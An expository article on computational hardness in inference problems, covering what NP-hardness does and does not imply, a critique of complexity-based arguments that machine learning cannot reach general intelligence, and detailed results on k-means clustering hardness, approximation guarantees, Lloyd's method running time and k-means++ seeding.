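# Worst-case hardness and practical success in inference problems: from k-means clustering to claims about general intelligence

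## What NP-hardness says and what it leaves open

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much work a computer must do to solve them. For problems classed as "NP-hard", nobody has found a method that is always right and always fast, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Many problems in statistics and machine learning are NP-hard, including splitting a data set into its best groups, working out how probable a hidden cause is given the evidence, and fitting a neural network to its training examples. Yet people handle problems of these kinds every day, often with short and rather crude programs.

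A proof of NP-hardness establishes something narrower than the everyday word "hard" suggests. Some researchers argue that because learning from data is NP-hard, machine learning will never produce human-like intelligence. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the proof establishes.

### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with blanks, and an instance is that question with the blanks filled in. The travelling salesman problem is to decide whether some round trip through a list of cities stays within a distance limit. Forty particular towns, the distances between them and a limit of 3,000 kilometres make up one instance. Theorists assign difficulty to the problem, meaning its whole infinite collection of instances, and never to a single instance. This is because any single instance can be solved trivially fast by a program that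 prints the right answer without reading the input. That program exists even if nobody yet knows the answer needed to write it.

A decision problem has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether any round trip fits within a given budget. Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best solution, here the shortest round trip. The two are closely related. Once we know the shortest trip, we can check whether it fits the budget, and if we can solve the decision problem, we can narrow down the shortest length by trying different budgets. Theorists mostly work with decision problems because they are easier to reason about, but most problems in statistics are optimisation problems.

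The running time of a method is the number of basic steps it takes, as a function of the size n of the instance. A method runs in polynomial time if that number is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Brute force usually takes longer than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses satisfiability, or SAT, as a standard example. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

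Suppose a brute-force search tries a billion choices a second. It takes about one second for thirty variables, about 13 days for fifty, and about 4 × 10¹³ years for a hundred, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. At the same speed, a method that needed n³ steps would finish the hundred-variable case in a thousandth of a second. A computer a thousand times faster would let the brute-force search handle only ten more variables in the same time.

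Because of this contrast, computer scientists treat "polynomial time" as the formal meaning of "tractable". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists several exceptions to this convention. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is useless but counts as tractable, while one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as intractable even though it takes fewer steps than an n² method on every input up to a size of about fifty million.

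### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a computer can check a proposed solution by substituting its values into the formula. The budget version of the travelling salesman problem is also in NP, with the route as the certificate.

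Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* dates the question to 1971, making it the most recent of the seven problems on the institute's list, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Nearly every hardness result about learning or inference depends on this conjecture or a related one.

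Theorists can prove that one problem is at least as hard as another by using a reduction. A polynomial-time reduction from problem X to problem Y is a function f, computable in polynomial time, that turns each instance x of X into an instance f(x) of Y with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, which computes f(x) and runs the algorithm for Y on it.

The reduction from SAT to integer programming is a simple example. A SAT formula can be written as a list of clauses, such as "x or not-y or z", that must all hold. Each clause translates into an inequality over variables that can only be 0 or 1, in this case x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1. The inequality fails only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, which is the only case in which the clause is false. So the formula has a solution exactly when all the inequalities can hold together. Deciding whether they can is a form of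 integer programming, which planners use for rosters and production schedules, so this problem is at least as hard as SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT is NP-complete. They encoded the entire run of a computation as one long formula, which has a solution exactly when the computation can end in "yes". After that, proving other problems NP-hard became much easier, because each proof needed only one reduction from a problem already known to be NP-hard.

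The hard instances in such a proof come from the translation itself, which here produces inequalities that encode a logical formula. A hospital's staff roster can also be written as a set of inequalities, but the proof does not show how hard those are to solve.

### What a hardness theorem rules out

Roughgarden (2020) explains in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* that if P ≠ NP, every method for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both.

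Each method fails on some instances, which may differ from one method to the next. There must be infinitely many of these failures, since a programmer could fix a finite number with a table of stored answers. But they can still be a tiny share of all instances, and the theorem doesn't establish how large that share is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites SAT as a problem that is NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time on average, or on large groups of instances that people care about.

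The theorem also doesn't put instances of any particular size out of reach. It concerns growth as n increases without limit, and gives no size at which instances become impractical to solve. It doesn't imply that 2ⁿ steps are necessary, only that no polynomial number is enough. Better algorithms can therefore make much larger instances practical. For the travelling salesman problem, checking every order of n cities means about n! routes. In 1962 Richard Bellman reduced the work to roughly 2ⁿn² steps by storing and reusing the best partial routes. For twenty cities, at a billion steps a second, checking every order takes about 77 years and Bellman's method takes less than half a second. Complexity theory classes both methods as intractable because their running times grow exponentially or faster.

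Even when finding the best solution is NP-hard, a simple method may be guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of it. For a minimization problem, this factor is called the approximation ratio, and a ratio of 2 means the result is never more than twice the optimum. In the vertex cover problem, the goal is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, but a method simple enough to carry out by hand achieves a ratio of 2. It picks a link that no chosen point touches, chooses both of its ends, and repeats until no such link remains. The picked links share no points, and any valid solution must include at least one end of each, so the method chooses at most twice as many points as the optimum.

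Roughgarden notes that in many cases even a near-best solution is NP-hard to compute. The travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances is one example. It is NP-complete to decide whether a road map allows a round trip that visits each town once and uses only existing roads. This question can be turned into a travelling salesman problem by setting the distance along each existing road to 1 and the distance between every other pair of towns to something enormous. A method that guaranteed a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest would have to avoid the enormous distances whenever possible, so its tour would show whether such a round trip exists. Proving that near-best solutions are hard to find takes a separate proof from the one for the best solution.

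Finally, proving that one problem is hard doesn't by itself show that related problems are hard, and solving a related problem may be enough. Suppose someone wants to know whether two 400-digit numbers have a common factor greater than 1. Breaking either number into its prime factors would settle it, but for some numbers of that length this is beyond present computers and methods. (Factoring isn't known to be NP-hard, but centuries of work have produced no fast method for ordinary computers.) Euclid's algorithm answers the question without factoring anything, by repeated division with remainder, and needs at most about 2,000 divisions. In clustering, too, the formal task differs from its purpose. The analyst minimises an objective such as k-means because she hopes that the minimum will reveal real groups in the data. It may be that clustering, as Roughgarden puts it, "is hard only when it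 doesn't matter". If the groups are there, she may be able to find them without reaching the exact minimum, and if they aren't, the minimum is of little interest to her.

### Three ways to measure a method

NP-hardness concerns the most difficult instances, so theorists who want to explain good performance need other measures. T(x) denotes the time a method takes on instance x.

Worst-case analysis rates the method by the largest T(x) among all instances of size n. A good result is the strongest guarantee possible, because it holds wherever the data came from. A bad result can mislead. Roughgarden's main example is the simplex method for linear programming, the task of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. George Dantzig proposed the method in the 1940s, and people routinely use it on problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear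 programs on which it takes exponential time. Linear programming isn't NP-hard, and the later ellipsoid method solves every instance in polynomial time, but it is much slower in practice, so someone who compared the two methods only by their worst cases would pick the slower one.

Average-case analysis rates the method by the expected value of T(x) when x comes from a stated probability distribution, so the result depends on how well that distribution matches real data. Roughgarden (2020) warns in *Distributional Analysis* that this approach can encourage people to overfit, designing a method around one assumption that doesn't hold for real data.

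Smoothed analysis combines worst-case and average-case analysis. It adds a little random noise to each instance, takes the expected running time, and rates the algorithm by the largest such expectation over all instances. If the hard instances are isolated, adding noise to one will usually produce an easier instance. This model is arguably realistic because measured data contain small errors anyway.

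### From hardness to a claim about AI

The argument about machine intelligence has a simple skeleton:

1. Learning from data is NP-hard.
2. To reach human-like intelligence, machine learning would have to solve that learning problem.
3. Therefore machine learning cannot get there.

Its fullest version is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who call their hardness result the Ingenia Theorem. They use "general intelligence" to mean the human ability to apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems. They accept that very simple situations may be solvable, but hold that anything of human complexity would require an "astronomical" amount of time and data. The Dutch trade magazine Computable put the conclusion more bluntly, reporting that there will never be enough computing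 power to create human-level general intelligence by machine learning.

All the gaps described above reappear in this argument. The largest concerns what "learning is NP-hard" means. An instance of a learning problem is a probability distribution from which examples are drawn, so the hardness claim is that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. Human behaviour is one highly structured distribution, and it need not be among those that cause the failure. Guerzhoy (2024) raises this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, and adds that nobody has shown human behaviour to be easy to learn either. To succeed, the argument must give a reason to think that it is hard to learn.

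A theorem about how running time grows doesn't give the number of steps needed at a particular size, so the claim "never enough computing power" also requires estimates of how large the relevant instances are and how many steps the best possible method takes at that size.

The argument is stronger on approximation. The formal task that van Rooij and colleagues define requires only matching human behaviour somewhat more often than chance would, with some modest probability of success. So if the rest of the proof applied to human behaviour, settling for a rough imitation would not avoid the hardness result.

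It is less clear that imitation is the right task. A system could be competent at the things people do while behaving quite unlike them, as a chess program is. A proof that copying human behaviour is hard would not apply to such a system without a further argument connecting imitation to competence.

The last step, from "NP-hard" to "cannot", leaves out heuristics, which are methods people use because they tend to work, even without a guarantee for every instance. Van Rooij and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, and they reason that anyone who makes this claim must have a tractable method that provably succeeds. That is a fair demand of someone who promises a result, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than impossibility, because an engineer may still find something that works without a guarantee.

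## k-means clustering: why the best solution is hard to find

Clustering means sorting data into groups of similar items without labels given in advance. A shop might cluster its customers by what they buy, and a biologist might cluster cells by which genes are active. The k-means objective is one of the most common ways to turn this aim into a problem with a definite answer. Finding that answer is NP-hard in general, but some versions are much easier.

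### The k-means objective

The analyst describes each item by d numbers, which make it a point in d-dimensional space, and chooses a number of clusters, k. A solution divides the n points into k clusters, and its cost is

cost = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖², summed over all n points x,

where μ(x) is the mean of the cluster that contains x, and ‖x − μ(x)‖ is the straight-line distance from x to that mean. The best solution is the one with the lowest cost. Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and k is 2. Putting 0 with 1 and 5 with 6 leaves every point half a unit from its mean, so the cost is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Separating 0 from the other three costs 14.

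The formula uses the mean because it minimises the sum of squared distances. For a cluster of m points with mean μ, the sum to any other point y is larger by exactly m‖y − μ‖². An analyst who knows the right clusters can therefore easily compute the right centres, and one who knows the right centres can easily recover the clusters by assigning each point to the nearest centre. Lloyd's method, the standard heuristic, alternates between these two steps. But at the start the analyst knows neither, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n points into two clusters, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred points.

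Dasgupta (2008), in *The hardness of k-means clustering*, also writes the cost without using cluster means. A cluster's cost equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of its points, divided by the number of points. For the cluster 1, 5, 6, this gives (16 + 25 + 1)/3 = 14, as before. In this form the cost depends only on the distances between points, which makes it easier to build hard instances.

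### Which versions are hard

The difficulty depends on whether k and d can grow with the data. If both are fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Parameterized Euclidean k-means* (2026) credits the best known exact algorithm to Inaba, Katoh and Imai (1994). In the best solution, every point belongs to its nearest centre, so flat boundaries halfway between the centres separate the clusters. Many positions of the centres produce the same clusters, and with k and d fixed, only a polynomial number of clusterings can arise this way. The algorithm tries them all, in time proportional to at most n^(kd+1).

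That running time is polynomial but slow. For a thousand points in the plane and three clusters, the exponent is 7 and the bound is 10²¹ steps, or about 30,000 years at a billion steps a second. Points on a line are much easier to cluster, because each cluster is an unbroken run of points. A program can build the best division of the first i points from the best divisions of shorter runs. *On the Complexity of Minimum Sum-of-Squares Clustering* (Aloise and Hansen, 2007) gives a running time for this method that grows only as n² times the number of clusters.

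If d can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for two clusters. Dasgupta proved this in 2008, as did *NP-hardness of Euclidean sum-of-squares clustering* (Aloise, Deshpande and colleagues, 2009). Dasgupta asked whether the problem was also hard in the plane when k can grow. *The planar k-means problem is NP-hard* (Mahajan, Nimbhorkar and Varadarajan, 2012) showed that it is. Vattani's *The hardness of k-means clustering in the plane* gave a separate proof that holds even if k grows only as a very small power of n.

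### A faulty proof and its replacement

People called k-means NP-hard long before anyone proved it. When Aloise and Hansen traced the claim through the literature in 2007, they found that many papers gave no reference for it. Others, including a paper by one of the two, mistakenly cited a 1978 paper by Brücker, which proves hardness for several clustering criteria but doesn't mention squared Euclidean distances.

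Drineas, Frieze, Kannan, Vempala and Vinay also attempted a proof, published in *Machine Learning* in 2004. They started from minimum bisection, the problem of splitting a network into two equal parts with as few links as possible between them. They turned each vertex of the network into a point. To force the two clusters to be equal in size, they gave each point its own coordinate, in which that point had some large value M and all the others had 0.

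Their calculation included the distance from M to the cluster's mean but left out the distances from the zeros to the mean. With the zeros included, a vertex's own coordinate adds M²(1 − 1/p) to the sum of squared distances in a cluster of p points. Summing over a cluster of p points and another of q points gives M²(p − 1) + M²(q − 1), which equals M²(n − 2) for any split of the n points. The extra coordinates therefore do not favour equal halves.

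Aloise and Hansen also showed that a different choice of coordinates would not help. In any data set with an even number of points (more than two), at least one equal split has a sum of squared distances at least as large as that of some split in which one side has two more points than the other. No choice of coordinates can therefore give every equal split a smaller sum than every unequal one, so a valid proof had to start from a different problem. In 2009, Aloise, Deshpande and colleagues stated that the 2004 proof is invalid and supplied a short replacement. Dasgupta had already called the earlier proof flawed when he published his own in January 2008.

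### From a graph to a set of points

Aloise and colleagues start from the densest cut problem. A graph is a set V of vertices and a set E of edges, each joining two vertices. A cut divides the vertices into two non-empty groups, P and Q. The density of the cut is |E(P,Q)|/(|P||Q|), where |E(P,Q)| is the number of edges between the groups and |P||Q| is the number of pairs with one vertex in each. The task is to find the cut with the highest density.

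Finding the densest cut is NP-hard because finding the sparsest cut is. Removing every edge from a graph and joining every pair of vertices that had none turns a cut of density D into one of density 1 − D, so the densest cut in one graph is the sparsest in the other. *A Study on Modularity Density Maximization* (2022) credits the hardness of the sparsest cut to Bonsma and colleagues, and adds that the problem stays hard when every vertex has the same number of edges.

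The survey *Theoretical Analysis of the k-Means Algorithm* (2016) sets out the translation into points. It begins by giving each edge an arbitrary direction. Each vertex then becomes a point with one coordinate per edge, which is 1 if the edge starts at that vertex, −1 if it ends there, and 0 if it doesn't touch the vertex. (These points are the rows of the graph's signed incidence matrix.)

Suppose we split the n points into two clusters, P with p points and Q with q points. The cost is a sum over coordinates, so we can compute it one edge at a time.

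- If both ends of the edge are in the same cluster, its coordinate there has one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. The mean is 0, so the two ends cost 1 each. In the other cluster the coordinate is always 0 and costs nothing. The edge contributes 2.
- If the edge runs between the clusters, P has one point with 1 or −1 in that coordinate and p − 1 points with 0. The mean is 1/p or −1/p, and the cost in P is (1 − 1/p)² + (p − 1)/p² = 1 − 1/p. In Q it is 1 − 1/q. The edge contributes 2 − (1/p + 1/q), which equals 2 − n/(pq).

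Every edge therefore costs 2, less n/(pq) if it runs between the clusters. Adding up all the edges gives

cost = 2|E| − n·|E(P,Q)|/(|P||Q|).

Because |E| and n are fixed for a given graph, the split of the points that minimizes the k-means objective is the densest cut. A fast exact method for two-cluster k-means would therefore also solve the densest cut problem quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

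A ring of four vertices can be used to check the formula. Since n and |E| are both 4, the cost is 8 minus four times the density. If the vertices alternate between clusters, all four edges run between the clusters, so the density is 4/4 and the cost is 4. If each cluster is a pair of neighbours, two edges run between them, so the density is 2/4 and the cost is 6. Separating one vertex from the other three gives a density of 2/3 and a cost of about 5.33. The coordinates give the same cost for the alternating clusters. With the edges directed around the ring, the first and third vertices are (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 1, 0). Their mean is (½, −½, ½, −½), and each lies at squared distance 1 from it, so together they contribute 2. The other two vertices also contribute 2, for a total of 4.

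The construction also shows what hard instances can look like. If every vertex has r edges, the squared distance between two points is 2r + 2 when an edge joins their vertices and 2r when it doesn't. For r = 50 the distances are about 10.1 and 10, so all the points are almost equally far apart. A thousand such points would have 25,000 coordinates each. Few analysts would think such data contained groups, yet k-means is NP-hard even when restricted to data sets of this kind, because the graph problem is hard even when every vertex has the same number of edges.

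### When near-best solutions are hard too

A proof that the best solution is NP-hard to find may rest on tiny differences in the k-means objective, and Dasgupta's proof is an extreme case. He starts from a version of SAT in which each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and at least one must be true and one false. Each literal becomes a point. A variable lies far from its negation, so a clustering with a low objective value puts them in different clusters, one for true literals and one for false. Literals from the same clause lie very slightly farther apart than most pairs, so the objective is lowest when every clause has literals in both clusters.

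An ordinary SAT formula with 100 clauses of three literals becomes 1,602 points. With the constants Dasgupta suggests, the smallest possible sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centers is about 800.0004 if the formula has a solution. If it has none, the minimum is higher, but the proof guarantees a difference of only about 0.0000008, or one part in a billion. A method that always came within one part in a million of the minimum would be good enough for any analyst, but it could still fail to tell these two cases apart.

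To show that near-best solutions are also hard to find, a proof needs instances whose costs differ by a fixed percentage, however large the instances get. Awasthi, Charikar, Krishnaswamy and Sinop gave such a proof in 2015, starting from the vertex cover problem, in which the chosen vertices must touch every edge (Lee, Schmidt and Wright, 2015, *Improved and Simplified Inapproximability for k-means*).

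The translation turns each edge of the graph into a point with a 1 in the coordinates of its two ends and 0 elsewhere. Two points are then at squared distance 2 if their edges share an end and 4 if they don't. By the pairwise formula, a cluster of m edges that all meet at one vertex adds m − 1 to the k-means objective. If k vertices cover the graph, grouping the edges by covering vertex therefore gives a total of |E| − k. If no k vertices cover the graph, any division into k clusters puts two edges that don't touch in the same cluster, and the total is higher. The graph must not contain triangles, because the three edges of a triangle all touch one another without meeting at a single vertex.

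Even a near-smallest vertex cover is NP-hard to find in such graphs, and if no vertex has too many edges, the translation preserves a fixed percentage gap. So for some constant above 1, no fast method can guarantee a solution within that factor of the best unless P = NP. Lee, Schmidt and Wright showed that the constant is at least 1.0013, according to the slides of the talk *Inapproximability of k-means* (2015). At that point, theorists had ruled out a guarantee of coming within 0.13% of the best solution, but had not ruled out looser guarantees.

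Cohen-Addad and Karthik raised the figure to 1.17 in 2019, and Cohen-Addad, Karthik and Lee raised it to 1.73 in 2022, according to *Spectral Dual Fitting for k-Means* (Anand, Charikar and colleagues, 2026). The larger figure depends on the Johnson Coverage Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that a well-known covering problem is as hard to approximate on certain highly structured inputs as it is in general. This conjecture is newer and less tested than P ≠ NP.

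Both figures are for a version of the problem in which the centres must come from a list given in the input. When the centres can go anywhere, as in the objective defined above, Cohen-Addad, Karthik and Lee give lower factors, about 1.06 if P ≠ NP and 1.36 under the hypothesis. An algorithm for the list version can be used on the free version with almost no loss in solution quality, because a good list of candidate centres is easy to generate. Hardness results for the list version don't automatically apply to the free version, because part of the difficulty may come from an awkward list.

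### The best guarantees so far

These hardness results for near-best solutions require both k and d to grow. *Local Search for Clustering in Almost-linear Time* (2025) lists several approximation schemes for cases where one of them is fixed. An approximation scheme is a family of polynomial-time methods that can come within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost. The 2015 slides listed the existence of such a scheme for fixed d and growing k as an open question, and several groups have since found one.

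| | Dimension d fixed | Dimension d can grow |
|---|---|---|
| **k fixed** | Polynomial time for the best solution | NP-hard for the best solution from k = 2; polynomial time within any chosen percentage |
| **k can grow** | NP-hard for the best solution from d = 2; polynomial time within any chosen percentage | NP-hard even to come within some fixed percentage |

An analyst who wants to sort customers into five groups has a small, fixed k, so a scheme exists for her problem even if she has recorded thousands of facts about each customer, but it may be too slow to be useful. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Parameterized Euclidean k-means* gives the running time of two early schemes as a polynomial in n and d multiplied by 2^((k/ε)^c), where ε is the allowed margin and c is a constant. For five clusters and a margin of 1%, k/ε is 500, so the exponent is 500^c.

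When k and d can both grow, the known guarantees are much looser. In the early 2000s, Kanungo and colleagues proved that a local search, which repeatedly swaps a few centres for others, comes within a factor of just over 9 of the optimum. Later methods reduced this factor to 6.36 and then to about 5.9. *An Improved Greedy Approximation for (Metric) k-Means* (2026) reached 5.83 with a method that works for any distances obeying the triangle inequality. Charikar and colleagues then reduced the Euclidean factor to just over 4, and *k-Clustering via Iterative Randomized Rounding* (2026) achieved the same factor with a different method. In July 2026 Anand and colleagues improved it to 3 + ln 2, or about 3.69, plus an arbitrarily small margin.

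The algorithm of Anand and colleagues belongs to a family that uses budgets to guarantee a ratio to the lowest cost without knowing what that cost is. It first replaces the limit of k centres with a fixed penalty for each centre it opens. Each point gets a budget that starts at zero, and all the budgets grow at the same rate. When the points' budgets, each reduced according to the point's distance from some possible centre, add up to the penalty, the algorithm opens that centre. A point's budget stops growing once it reaches the squared distance to an open centre.

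When the algorithm finishes, the budgets add up to at least the objective value of its solution. The difficult part is proving that this total, divided by the approximation ratio, is a lower bound on the objective value of every possible solution. Together, these two facts guarantee that the algorithm's objective value is at most the ratio times the lowest possible value. In earlier versions, some points' budgets covered their distance to a centre more than once. Anand and colleagues removed this excess while still proving the lower bound, which accounts for most of their improvement.

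An algorithm that applies a penalty for each centre can open slightly more than k of them. If the best solution with a few fewer centres would be almost as good, the algorithm can aim for a smaller number. Otherwise, removing a centre makes the best solution noticeably worse, and for such data Anand and colleagues have a separate algorithm that comes within a factor of just over 2 of the optimum. So even in this worst-case analysis, the guarantee is better for data sets in which every cluster matters.

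The 3.694 result also shows that, if P ≠ NP, k-means is easier to approximate in ordinary Euclidean space than with general distances, although the two problems had looked equally hard. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1 + 8/e, about 3.94, for general distances. The new algorithm guarantees 3.694 for points in Euclidean space.

A factor of 3.694 is a weak guarantee for any particular data set. For points spread evenly along a line, the lowest cost falls as 1/k², so an analyst who asked for 100 clusters could get a result no better than the best one with 52. A solution with nearly the lowest cost can also group the points wrongly. Ben-David (2015), in *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions*, distinguishes closeness in cost from closeness between the clusterings themselves. For example, four points at the corners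 of a rectangle with sides 1 and 1.01 can be paired along the short sides, at a cost of 1, or along the long sides, at a cost of about 1.02. The second solution is only 2% worse, but it puts half the points in the wrong cluster. Ben-David also notes that for most NP-hard clustering problems there is no efficient way to measure how far a given solution is from the best, so an analyst may be unable to tell that a clustering is poor.

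The gap between what theorists have ruled out and what they can guarantee is still wide. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can always come within about 6% of the minimum sum of squared distances when centres can go anywhere and both k and d are free to grow. The best proven guarantee allows a sum up to about 269% above the minimum. If the Johnson Coverage Hypothesis is true, the 6% becomes 36%, but it would still be unknown whether some fast method can always stay within twice the minimum.

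## k-means clustering: why simple methods usually do well

Theorists have built data sets on which Lloyd's method, often called "the k-means algorithm", runs for an exponential number of steps, and others on which it stops at a clustering far worse than the best. Analysts rarely encounter the first problem, and choosing better starting points greatly reduces the second.

### Lloyd's method step by step

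The analyst begins with k centres, often k data points picked at random. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

It stops when a round changes nothing.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance from the points to their centres. In step 1, a point changes cluster only if another centre is nearer, so its squared distance falls. In step 2, each centre moves to the mean of its cluster's points, which minimises the sum of their squared distances to the centre. The total keeps falling until the method stops, so no clustering can come up twice. There are only finitely many ways to divide n points into k clusters, so the method must stop.

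The method can stop at a poor solution. Suppose the data are the four corners of a rectangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high, and k is 2. Pairing the two left corners and the two right corners gives the minimum total squared distance between the points and their means, which is 1. Pairing the top two and the bottom two puts each mean 5 units from its points, so the total is 4 × 25 = 100. If the method reaches this second grouping, it stops there, because each corner is at squared distance 25 from its own mean and 26 from the other.

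If the analyst picks two corners at random as starting centres, this happens whenever both lie on the same short side, which is one time in three. A wider rectangle makes the result worse. At a width of 1,000, the sum of squared distances is a million for the bad solution and still 1 for the good one. Arthur and Vassilvitskii point out in *k-means++* that Lloyd's method therefore has no approximation ratio, even with random starting centres and a fixed number of points and clusters.

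### How long it runs

The k-means method is fast on real data. The number of rounds is generally much smaller than the number of points, according to a standard textbook on pattern classification quoted in *How Slow is the k-Means Method?* (Arthur and Vassilvitskii, 2006). But the paper also shows that on some data sets the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 2^(c√n), where n is the number of points and c is a positive constant.

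Their construction starts from any data set on which the method takes some number of rounds, and adds a "reset widget", a group of extra points and a few extra centres far from the rest. During the original run, the extra points stay assigned to the same centres. When that run finishes, one centre reaches a new position just close enough to capture an extra point. This sets off a chain of reassignments that pushes the original centres back to where they began, and the run starts again. Each widget doubles the number of rounds, so adding t of them takes about t² points and gives at least 2ᵗ rounds.

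Arthur and Vassilvitskii choose the starting centres to suit their construction, but they also give a version in which the centres are random data points and the number of rounds still exceeds every polynomial with high probability. Both versions need many dimensions. Vattani (2008), in *k-means requires exponentially many iterations even in the plane*, showed that two dimensions are enough and raised the exponent in the lower bound on rounds from a multiple of √n to a multiple of n. He compares his construction to a row of watchmen. Each wakes the one before him twice and then falls asleep, so the number of times the first one wakes doubles with every watchman added.

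Each watchman in Vattani's data is a group of seven points with two centres, so the number of clusters grows in proportion to the number of points. With fewer clusters, the lower bound is exponential only in k. The bound matters little to an analyst who wants five clusters from a million points in the plane, because for fixed k and d the number of rounds is at most polynomial in n.

*The Complexity of the k-means Method* (Roughgarden and Wang, 2016) partly explains the long runs. It proves that predicting where Lloyd's method will finish, given the data and the starting centres, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

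Their proof builds a logic circuit out of data points. Each centre's position represents true or false. A centre in the "true" position captures different points from one in the "false" position, and this difference passes the value on to the next gate. Reset widgets then feed the circuit's output back in as its input, an exponential number of times if necessary. So under standard assumptions, no shortcut can always find the final centres much faster than running the method. But an analyst who wants a good clustering doesn't need those particular centres. A different clustering would serve her just as well if its total squared distance from points to centres were similar.

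All these constructions depend on exact positions, with points only slightly nearer to one centre than to another, so a little noise would disrupt them. Arthur, Manthey and Röglin (2009) used smoothed analysis to turn this intuition into a theorem in *k-Means has Polynomial Smoothed Complexity*. In their model, an adversary chooses any n points with coordinates between 0 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to every coordinate. They proved that the expected running time of Lloyd's method on the noisy points is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ.

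A very long run is possible only if nearly all of its rounds lower the k-means objective by tiny amounts. When a point moves from one cluster to another, the decrease is twice the distance between the two centres times the point's distance from the boundary halfway between them. A tiny decrease therefore needs a point almost exactly on the boundary, or two centres almost in the same place, and noise makes both unlikely. The proof is hard because the boundaries themselves depend on the noisy points, and because the method could pass through as many as n^(3kd) clusterings. With so many, it isn't enough to show that each one is unlikely to produce a tiny decrease. Arthur and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the possible rounds into a much smaller number of types, so that the rounds of one type tend either to all make small decreases or to all avoid them.

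The polynomial bound on the number of rounds is enormous. It is proportional to n³⁴k³⁴d⁸(log n)⁴/σ⁶, and for a thousand points the first factor alone is 10¹⁰². Arthur and colleagues did not try to reduce the exponents and say they are too large to match what people observe. The theorem adds nothing for small problems, because the worst-case limit of (k²n)^(kd) rounds is already far lower. With a thousand points in the plane and three clusters, that limit is about 5 × 10²³. So the result explains why nobody runs into the exponential cases, but it doesn't predict how long a typical run takes. It also assumes small Gaussian errors that some data lack, such as answers to a yes-or-no questionnaire coded as 0 and 1.

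Adding noise doesn't fix the rectangle example, either. If each corner moves by a hundredth of a unit, the bad solution is still stable and its objective value is still about 100, so a method that stops quickly may have stopped at a bad solution.

### Choosing the starting centres

The usual remedy is to start from better centres. Arthur and Vassilvitskii's k-means++ picks the first centre uniformly at random from the data points. It then picks each further centre from the data points, with each point's probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. Choosing the k centres this way takes about as much work as one round of Lloyd's method, which then runs from those centres.

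Suppose the first centre is the rectangle's bottom-left corner. The squared distances from it to the other three corners are 1, 100 and 101, so the top-left corner, the bad choice, has a 1 in 202 chance of being picked next, compared with 1 in 3 under uniform picking.

Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that, for every data set, the expected cost of the k chosen centres is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the optimum, or about 34 times for ten clusters. This bound holds before Lloyd's method runs, and Lloyd's method never increases the cost.

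The proof compares the chosen centres with the clusters of the best solution. If one of those clusters receives a centre picked uniformly from its points, its expected cost is exactly twice its cost in the best solution. Picking by squared distance favours outlying points, so the factor can be higher, but Arthur and Vassilvitskii showed that it is at most 8. If every cluster received exactly one centre, the expected total cost would therefore be at most 8 times that of the best solution.

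The logarithm comes from draws that land in a cluster that already has a centre, since each one risks leaving another cluster without one. The extra squared error that a covered cluster can cause this way at any one draw is at most its current squared error divided by the number of clusters still without a centre. At least k − 1 clusters have no centre at the first draw after the initial one, at least k − 2 at the next, and so on. Adding up these bounds gives the cluster's squared error times 1/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 2) + … + 1, a sum close to ln k.

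Theorists have since found almost exactly how bad k-means++ can be. Makarychev, Reddy and Shan lowered the factor of 8 to 5 in 2020. Reddy (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio of k-means++ Is 2 ln k + O(1)*, then showed that the worst expected ratio lies between 2H(k−1) + 2 and 2H(k−2) + 5, where H(j) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j. For ten clusters that means between 7.7 and 10.4. A cluster with a badly placed centre is more likely to receive another, because its points are far from the centres chosen so far. The earlier proofs had assumed that the error in such a cluster stays large until the end. Reddy showed that the later centres reduce the error enough to bring the factor in front of ln k down to 2. It cannot be lower, because Arthur and Vassilvitskii had already found data sets on which it is at least 2.

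For large k, this guarantee is weaker than the factor of about 3.69 that the best approximation algorithm achieves. Adding a few steps of local search after the seeding narrows the gap. According to *k-means++: few more steps yield constant approximation* (2020), these steps bring the k-means objective within a constant factor of the optimum, with a probability that approaches 1 as k grows.

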